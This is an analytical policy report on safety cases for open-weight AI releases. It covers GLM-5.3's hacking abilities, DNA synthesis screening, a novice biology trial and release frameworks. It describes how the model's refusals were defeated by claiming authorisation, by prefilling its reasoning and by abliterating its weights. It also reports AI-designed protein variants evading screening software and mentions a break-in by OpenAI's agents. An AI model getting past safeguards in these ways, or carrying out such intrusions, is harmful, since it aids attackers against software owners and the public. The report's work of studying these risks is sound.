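SC Media UK and ilSoftware.it describe the 1,097 as medium to high severity, but Axios and noze, which took its wording from Z.ai's own ledger, use "critical" and "high".

Embargoed details usually stay secret until the maintainers have a fix, so someone was repairing at least some of the 98%. A safety case would need the number of patches, which neither figure gives. Z.ai's findings average about nine per project, and many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to check them. An earlier CyberGym search produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities, as noze points out. Z.ai's entries may already have been screened like this, which would leave maintainers less work.

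The ledger also doesn't measure GLM-5.3 alone. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings, and university laboratories and another security company submitted many of the rest. Axios reports that Z.ai credits the findings to its GLM models in general.

Even a complete set of patches would cover only flaws that someone had already found. After the release, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine in the course of a day, with less than an hour of attention from Anthropic's researchers. It then combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Patches also protect only people who install them, and the exploit that Flash built used flaws that were already public.

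Defenders got much more time from Anthropic than from Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, describes how the company gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That programme began roughly four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the two-week delay made up only about an eighth of the adaptation window. Z.ai has also offered a programme in which maintainers can have a GLM model scan their code, which could keep reducing the risk after the release.

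### Time to harden the refusals

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the published weights.

Anthropic tested how well that training held up. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented it as an authorised security exercise. When they wrote the opening of the model's private reasoning, which anyone running their own copy can do, the figure rose to 92%. An "abliterated" copy, whose weights they had edited to suppress refusals, complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the editing cut refusals from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same.

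Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", and note that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access as the safer choice, so its judgment deserves some suspicion. The comparison is also uneven, since no outsider can edit Claude's weights. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, and Irregular's results support the conclusion about GLM-5.3, since the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused in ten exercises that involved building an exploit.

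More training may not solve the problem behind the 64% figure. Z.ai wanted the model to help with legitimate security testing, but a criminal can claim to have permission in the same words as a professional who has it. Without the account checks of a hosted service, a developer has to choose between a model that is less useful to defenders and one that accepts any claim of permission. Hardening supports, at most, a claim about careless misuse.

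### Use and misuse since the release

The model's Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. Several developers published modified versions within days of the release, according to Kumari.

Open models have already helped defenders in at least one serious case. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. This supports Z.ai's claim that defenders need models they can run themselves, but it is weaker evidence for releasing a model much better at building exploits than GLM-5.2.

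There is less evidence of misuse. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Axios does not link it to a GLM model. Press accounts of Anthropic's and Irregular's work describe only controlled tests, not real attacks using GLM-5.3.

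That is mildly reassuring, but the weights had been out for little more than a month when those accounts appeared. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators may be unable to tell which model wrote an exploit. Z.ai can still monitor customers of its hosted service. Publishing the misuse it detects there would give outsiders some idea of what people attempt with the model, though it would probably miss the most careful users.

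## DNA synthesis screening and other defences the developer does not run

A model can give an attacker information about biology, but the attacker still needs physical material and the skill to work with it. A developer can therefore argue that a capable open model is safe to release because something outside the model will stop the harm. Z.ai in effect made this argument about hacking when it released GLM-5.3. In biology, the main defence of this kind is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what was ordered and who ordered it.

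### How suppliers check an order

Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA and RNA from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how these companies screen orders. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, consider whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fulfil, delay or reject the order.

Suppliers in the United States began screening DNA synthesis orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations had written screening software by the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has long asked its members to screen orders.

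Most of this software looks for similarity to known threats, so it can flag harmless sequences and miss dangerous ones that look unlike anything in the database. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a standard matching program, in which about 34% of results wrongly suggested a link to a pathogen or toxin. Staff have to investigate false alarms like these, which costs money and delays legitimate research. To address the missed threats, *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

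### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that replaces a 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who each customer is, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years.

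The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Each machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap in the US federal framework for DNA synthesis screening is that it does not cover laboratories, companies and individuals who use private money. A supplier that serves both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but is not required to. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with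 audits and adversarial tests.

Elsewhere the rules are mostly proposals or advice. Except for the American row, the table shows the position in June 2026 as Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

| Place | Instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Binding on buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 |
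| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act (December 2025) | Would bind suppliers and require screening functions in benchtop machines |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would make screening a legal duty, with offences for non-compliance |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary |
| Much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and parts of Latin America | None that mentions screening explicitly | None |

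Screening rules in large markets may influence suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That seems plausible for exporters, but suppliers with only local customers would not have this incentive.

### How much of the market screening covers

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. That proportion probably understates the share of orders that suppliers screen, because it counts tiny and very large companies equally and some companies may screen without saying so. A safety case would need the share of orders screened or, better still, the share of suppliers that would sell to a stranger.

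A supplier can also have a screening system that doesn't work. In a red-team exercise, testers placed orders on behalf of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that, combined, would have been enough to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 industry consortium members tested. This is the strongest evidence against relying on screening as it has worked until now, and the new American policy responds to it in part by having NIST test suppliers instead of accepting their own assurances.

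*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out screening targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose the world meets both targets, and take the 90% to apply to the suppliers that screen. Then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. If someone tried three suppliers at random, the chance that at least one would ship is

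1 − 0.72^3 ≈ 63%

while the chance that at least one would flag the order is

1 − 0.28^3 ≈ 98%

At these levels, screening is much better at detecting an attempt than at preventing one, so its value depends on whether the supplier reports the order and whether the police act in time. Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to pass such signals to law enforcement, which they call an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders. Real attackers also wouldn't choose suppliers at random. Another 2030 target is that nobody should easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

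### The AI-redesigned proteins

Software that recognises known threats could miss a dangerous protein if AI can rewrite it to look different but work the same way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with suppliers and the makers of screening software in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They used specialised AI design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, then checked whether the software flagged them.

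Not all of the DNA synthesis screening tools tested could reliably detect AI-designed protein variants. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The software makers then wrote patches, after which the tools flagged an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep the original protein's function.

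The study is good evidence that friendly testers can find a gap and close it quickly. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. It also notes that the researchers worked only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The real gap may therefore have been smaller than the number of missed variants suggests.

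However, the 97% is an average over several tools, and an order passes through only the tool its supplier uses. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a later test of four patched tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two of the four reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which the American policy starts to apply. The other two improved after further upgrades. A supplier that had installed the first patch but no later upgrades could still have had a weak tool.

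Both studies also started from proteins already known to be dangerous. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, an expert described predicting which new synthetic proteins might be harmful as a significant future challenge. Patching against altered versions of known threats gives little assurance about such new proteins.

### Laboratory skill as a second barrier

Someone who obtains the material still has to do the laboratory work. Biologists often stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. If a model cannot teach this skill, novices may fail however good its written answers are.

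Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

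| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In cell culture, the gap between the groups fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among regular attenders. Participants with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though they did not finish more often.

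The trial would give a developer only weak evidence that a capable model does not make a novice dangerous, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the success rate.

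The study's design biases the estimate in both directions. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But they could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home, and received just four hours of training on the models. Two in five participants with model access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

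The most important question for a safety case is why the novices failed. Better models would help if the cause was bad advice, but not much if it was poor manual skill. According to Homeland Security Newswire, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. More people than they expected managed cell culture, the task they had thought most dependent on tacit skill. At least part of the barrier in 2025 was therefore the models' mistakes, and a developer cannot assume that a stronger model will make as many.

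The trial's models are no longer ahead of the open ones, either. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants partway through, and that December DeepSeek released an open model that scored higher on many reasoning tests. People may also become able to hire the skill they lack. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on securing automated laboratories and contract research companies, which suggests that its staff do not expect lack of skill to be enough protection.

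### Software defenders and the July letter

Cyber defence differs from biology because defenders can use the same model as attackers. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The companies have commercial reasons for their view, as does Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied within days that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

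The best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Its staff turned to open models because the guardrails on closed models misclassified their work on the attackers' code as an attack.

That case shows that defenders need capable models that will do security work, but not that the weights have to be public. A hosted service that recognised Hugging Face as a legitimate defender would also have solved the problem. However, a small organisation in an emergency may not be on anyone's list of trusted users. Open models are useful to such organisations, and a ban would leave them waiting for a company's approval.

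Equal access to a model does not give attackers and defenders equal results, which complicates a safety case. An attacker needs one working flaw, but defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get everyone who runs the software to install it. Z.ai's two-week search before it published GLM-5.3 dealt mainly with finding flaws. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that the net effect depends on whether defences adapt faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. A developer could measure this for the software most at risk, for instance by recording how many systems still lack a fix 30 or 90 days after it appears. If most do, a model that can exploit published flaws is dangerous no matter how many defenders also use it.

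### The adaptation window

The adaptation window limits how long defenders have to put defences in place, and recent estimates of it are short. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI estimate that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* gives an average of about three months for general ability but cites no source, so it deserves less weight. None of these figures is specific to biology.

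Makers of screening software can patch it within four to seven months, but a new rule takes much longer. The American screening policy stems from an executive order of May 2025 and takes full force in October 2027, 29 months later. A developer relying on a defence that takes 29 months to put in place would have to hold its model back for another 22 months if open models are seven months behind, or 25 months if they are four months behind.

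A developer cannot assume that defenders will be ready when it releases a model, and biology may already be an example. OpenAI began treating one of its hosted models as High capability in biology in July 2025. Even if open models lag by 12 months, the longest lag that Casper and colleagues cite, one would have matched it by July 2026, more than a year before the screening policy is fully in force. OpenAI's rating did not prove that its model could help a novice make a weapon, and open models may be further behind in biology than in hacking.

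The window also helps only if defenders learn about the capability. A closed developer can inform them by reporting its test results or giving trusted defenders early access. If the first public sign of a capability is an open release, defenders get no window.

### What a safety case would have to show

These findings do not rule out relying on an outside defence, and engineers often depend on systems that other people run. To rely on an outside defence, a developer would have to show five things, which the table applies to the three defences discussed here.

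| Condition | DNA screening | Laboratory skill | Software patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the defence applies wherever an attacker could go | About one supplier in ten is known to screen | Applies to novices, not to trained people | Applies only where owners install the fix |
| Maintenance: someone keeps it working as threats change | Needs repeated updates; NIST's work depends on available funding | Nobody maintains it | Varies widely; many projects rely on volunteers |
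| Independence: the model does not weaken it | Partial; AI design tools have already got past some software | Doubtful; better advice and automated laboratories may erode it | Weak; the model finds flaws for both sides |
| Owner: a named body answers for it | Suppliers and NIST for federally funded orders in the US; unclear elsewhere | None | Each maintainer and each system's owner |
| Plan for failure: someone will notice and respond | Reports to the FBI and updates to the software | None | Emergency patches, or disconnecting the system |

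A developer that combines several defences can easily overlook whether they are independent. Zakaria and colleagues describe biosecurity as a stack of layers, each with holes, which together stop more than any one of them. That is right as long as the holes do not line up. Suppose screening stops 72% of attempts and lack of skill stops 95% of the rest. Then 0.28 × 0.05, or 1.4%, succeed. Now suppose a better model weakens both defences, so that screening stops 50% and lack of skill stops 80% of the rest. The share that succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, about seven times as high, even though each defence still stops at least half of the attempts that reach it. Multiplying the original figures would understate the risk.

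Monrad and colleagues write that, because of recent AI agents, many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further patches, and that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques. They think better software and rules can keep up. A developer who agrees would still need to test the screening tools against its own model before release, with the model's refusals removed. This would be narrower and more useful than asking whether screening works in general.

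As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, although their 2030 targets depend on that work. An AI developer can't order a DNA supplier to screen, but it can pay for testing and updates and press for laws. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening. Their support is welcome, but a company that calls for mandatory screening cannot easily claim in a safety case that screening already protects the public.

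A developer could commit to publishing a model's weights only after NIST has verified the main screening tools and an outside team has failed to get dangerous orders past a sample of suppliers. The safety case would then rest on a condition that outsiders could check, rather than on a general hope that society's defences will work. This would not address countries without screening rules, where a single supplier that doesn't screen may be enough for someone to obtain dangerous DNA.

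The plan for a screening failure has to work without a recall. The developer of a hosted model could restrict biology questions on the day it learned of a serious gap in screening, but the developer of an open model could only warn suppliers and governments and help them repair the gap while every copy stayed in use. The plan should therefore name who would detect the failure, whom they would tell, how long a repair would take, and what would happen if no repair were available. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority and move to other defences. A developer that had relied on screening to justify an open release could not withdraw the weights.

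## Rules and frameworks that set conditions for open release

OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai each decided for themselves what to show before publishing a model's weights. American federal policy would not have required them to show more, but European law imposes duties on developers of the most capable open models. Concordia AI and Z.ai have since written a voluntary framework for open releases. Other researchers propose graded access, in which the danger a model poses determines who can get it and on what terms.

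### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. It considered restricting them or promoting openness, but chose to monitor the risks while preparing to respond. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

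NTIA wrote in *Public Safety*, its chapter on misuse, that publishing weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". It still judged open models by their marginal risk in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, helped with such weapons more than open sources on the internet did. For hacking, it thought the added risk was uncertain, and perhaps most significant in phishing.

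A footnote in the chapter reports that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities is "far from final" once the weights are public.

NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. If officials monitor for a year and then decide that a class of models is dangerous, they can restrict future releases, but everything published during that year stays available. The approach works best when a danger appears in closed models first. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, since developers don't have to show anything until officials can justify a restriction.

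Since then, the government has done more to test closed models than open ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing models before release, and officials previewed it to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open models and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which their developers would submit voluntarily. Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Bloomberg report.

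The framework depends on cooperation, which the government could hardly expect from Chinese developers. A lobbyist told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. Outsiders cannot check the exact terms, because the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

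The reported decision concerns tests before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has tested Chinese open models after release, and Just Security counted five reports on these tests between January 2025 and August 2026. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Tests at that stage can warn defenders but can't stop the release.

As a result, the government tests only models that their developers could withdraw. This is partly defensible because, if open models trail closed ones by a few months, tests of closed models give officials some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But those tests don't show whether a particular open model is safe to publish, or how dangerous someone could make it.

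Most of the later debate in Washington has been about dependence on China. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a House report on the subject and notes that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, went to open-weight models in August. Most of those models were Chinese. In November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule would cover businesses that use a model but not someone misusing a private copy.

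Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The independent evaluation would be an improvement, but a fixed schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass models on time.

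Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all released open weights. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for internal controls a month later. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns publishing weights.

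### What European law requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Under *Article 53.2*, reproduced on myctrl.tools, a developer qualifies by publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. The exemptions do not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

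| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Notify the European Commission, evaluate and attack the model in tests, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Does not apply | Applies |

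The computing threshold is a poor guide to which open releases need scrutiny. OpenAI spent 2.1 million hours of H100 time on gpt-oss-120b. At the precision usually used for training, an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the total was at most

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

which is below the threshold. The Act's presumption would therefore miss a release that OpenAI thought risky enough to justify months of worst-case testing. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to do so before release for the duties to affect the decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes a related point: better algorithms get more capability from the same computing, so a compute threshold should only ever raise a model's risk rating.

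The terms of the licence can also disqualify a model from the open source exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence fails if it limits use to research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The licences for Muse Spark Open and GLM-5.3 set extra conditions for companies above a revenue threshold, so they probably fail too. A developer that restricts use in its licence can therefore have more paperwork than one that allows any use.

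Developers of models with systemic risk can show compliance with EU rules by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* also accepts "alternative adequate means". *Beyond the Binary* reports that the code's drafters applied the same core safety measures to open and closed models, but acknowledged that developers would have trouble monitoring misuse once the weights were released. The drafters therefore placed more emphasis on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

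Some of the other duties are hard to apply to open models. Signatories must report an incident affecting critical infrastructure within about two days, but a developer may never learn that its model was involved. The Act's duties can pass to someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk. This should be enforceable against a company selling a modified model, but not against an anonymous person who has removed a model's refusals.

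### When one model's evidence stands for another

The code lets a developer reuse the evidence for one model when it releases another. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but not if they cannot find a qualified one or if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. Developers of models that are "similarly safe or safer" need not publish summaries of their safety work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

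Comparing a new model with one already assessed avoids duplicate work when both are hosted, but it can mislead when the new model is open. If both score 50 on a test of dangerous biology, they would look equally safe, even though only the hosted model has filters and account checks.

A fair comparison would use either the hosted model with its safeguards switched off or another open model as the reference, and would include fine-tuned versions of both the new model and the reference. The reference model should also have had its own full evaluation. Otherwise a developer could compare each model with the previous one and never repeat the original tests, while small increases in risk added up. Meta, which has not signed the code, made a similar comparison when it inferred two of Muse Glimmer's ratings from Muse Spark's.

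### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They adapted a framework for AI models in general by replacing each step that depended on the developer keeping control of the model. The new framework covers only models near the frontier in dangerous fields.

They leave out loss of control because they know of no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than hosted release does. That reason is weak because no one could shut down every copy of an open model that started to behave dangerously.

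The framework uses four factors to decide how much capability is too much.

| Factor | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, and who oversees them | People can use it anywhere, without central oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, operating errors and the model's own behaviour | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
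| Enabling capability | The skills that make a harm possible, especially those attackers lack | Testers have to judge what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too |

Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to compare the two through a "holistic judgment" and offer no formula for doing so.

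Resilience is the hardest of the four to judge, because weights spread to every country at once. Even if a developer might reasonably find that American software owners patch quickly, or that European DNA suppliers will soon have to screen orders, an attacker can work from a country with neither protection, and a pathogen released there could spread. For harms that cross borders, the developer should judge resilience by the least protected place an attacker could work from.

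Concordia AI and Z.ai want lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, but they don't suggest how much lower. Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards, by the developer and by hosting platforms | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating an open release |
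| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

### Applying the framework to one model

Suppose a developer has an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws, and scores it from 0 to 100 on a hacking test (all numbers here are invented). For a hosted model, the yellow zone starts at 60 and the red zone at 80. For an open release, the developer lowers both thresholds by 15, to 45 and 65. The model scores 50 after ordinary training and 62 after worst-case fine-tuning.

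The model would be green as a hosted service, since its score of 50 is below the threshold of 60. As an open release it is yellow by either score, though the fine-tuned version is only 3 points short of red. Applying the lower thresholds to the fine-tuned score may be too strict, because they are lower partly to allow for modification. Applying the hosted thresholds would be too lenient, because they assume monitoring that an open release does not have. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave this choice to the developer's judgment. It matters here because a slightly larger threshold reduction, of 20 points, would put the fine-tuned model in the red zone.

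The developer then has to weigh resilience. Suppose large companies patch their software within two weeks, while hospitals and small firms take several months. The model could help attackers exploit published flaws during those months, so the developer keeps the yellow rating and releases the model in stages, starting with a hosted service.

Most of the yellow zone's extra safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so, as with GLM-5.3, the delay helps only if something changes in the meantime. The framework would be clearer if it required a developer to show, before the last stage, what had moved the model toward green, such as faster patching, evidence that the model is less dangerous than it seemed, or a new version trained without the relevant data.

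Suppose the developer publishes anyway, and six months later someone builds better software for running the model as an agent, which raises its score to 70 and moves it from yellow to red. Concordia AI and Z.ai write that the response must shift to "ecosystem-level responses", because no one can reverse the release. Hosting platforms could take down dangerous copies, maintainers could patch the most exposed software, and other AI companies could watch for similar attacks on their own services. The developer can ask for this help but cannot return the model to yellow on its own.

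The framework also matches the amount of testing to how far the model is behind the best closed models, with light checks for one well below them. That keeps costs down for small developers. But the best closed models keep improving, so in a few years a model well below them could still be more dangerous than any open model available today. The fixed red lines should catch such a model, but only if the developer tests it thoroughly enough to discover that it has crossed one.

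### Two proposals for graded access

*Beyond the Binary* and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* both reject a simple choice between open and closed models. They differ on who decides how a model is released and on what happens to the most dangerous models.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would develop tests and risk thresholds, and developers would prepare a plan for staged release. Most models could still be fully open. If a model exceeded the threshold but was valuable to science, developers would let only verified researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other users could run it in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights.

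Controlled downloads are riskier than the comparison with medical data suggests, because one leak can make the model public. Suppose 500 laboratories have the weights, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

With 20 laboratories it is about 10%. Sandboxes avoid most of this risk, though they limit some kinds of research.

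Toh and Jain's *MAIAM* proposes that regulators or an independent evaluation body assign every system to one of three tiers: learning, exploration or full-scale frontier AI. The tier would depend on the highest of four separate ratings: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's field, and its use and safety record. Developers could publish the weights of learning models freely and those of some exploration models, but not those of frontier models.

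Suppose the hacking model from the example above rates as tier 2 on capability, consequences and use, but can also work for long periods without supervision, which Toh and Jain treat as a reason for tier 3. Its tier is then

max(2, 3, 2, 2) = 3

and its developer could not publish the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai would allow a staged release, and Özcan and colleagues might limit downloads to verified researchers.

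The autonomy rating is difficult to apply to an open model, because autonomy depends partly on the software around the model. A developer could submit a chatbot that only answers questions, and someone else could turn the same weights into an agent. Toh and Jain argue that regulators can learn little about modified versions of a model by evaluating the original. By the same reasoning, regulators should rate an open model by the most autonomous system someone could plausibly build with it.

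Toh and Jain handle missing evidence well. If a developer hasn't shown that its model is safe, or testers have shown that its safeguards can be removed, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the evidence is available. Under NTIA's approach, by contrast, uncertainty favours publication. The main drawback of Toh and Jain's system is that mistakes would keep useful models from people who need them. They accept that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers in some countries would publish anyway, so their system could make such releases rarer but not end them.

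### Which of them ask for an argument

Tests and documents can supply the evidence for a safety case, but not its argument.

| Instrument | What a developer must show before publishing weights | Form | Treatment of finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 approach | Nothing | Government monitoring | Acknowledged, but only later releases could face limits |
| American testing framework of 2026 | Nothing, since open models are exempt | None for open models | Open models get less scrutiny than closed ones |
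| EU AI Act and code | For models with systemic risk, evaluations and a judgment that the risk is acceptable | Mostly tests and documents, with some argument | Drafters acknowledged the difficulty of monitoring |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | That the model is in the green zone, even after malicious modification | Tests followed by an overall judgment | Central; lower thresholds for open models |
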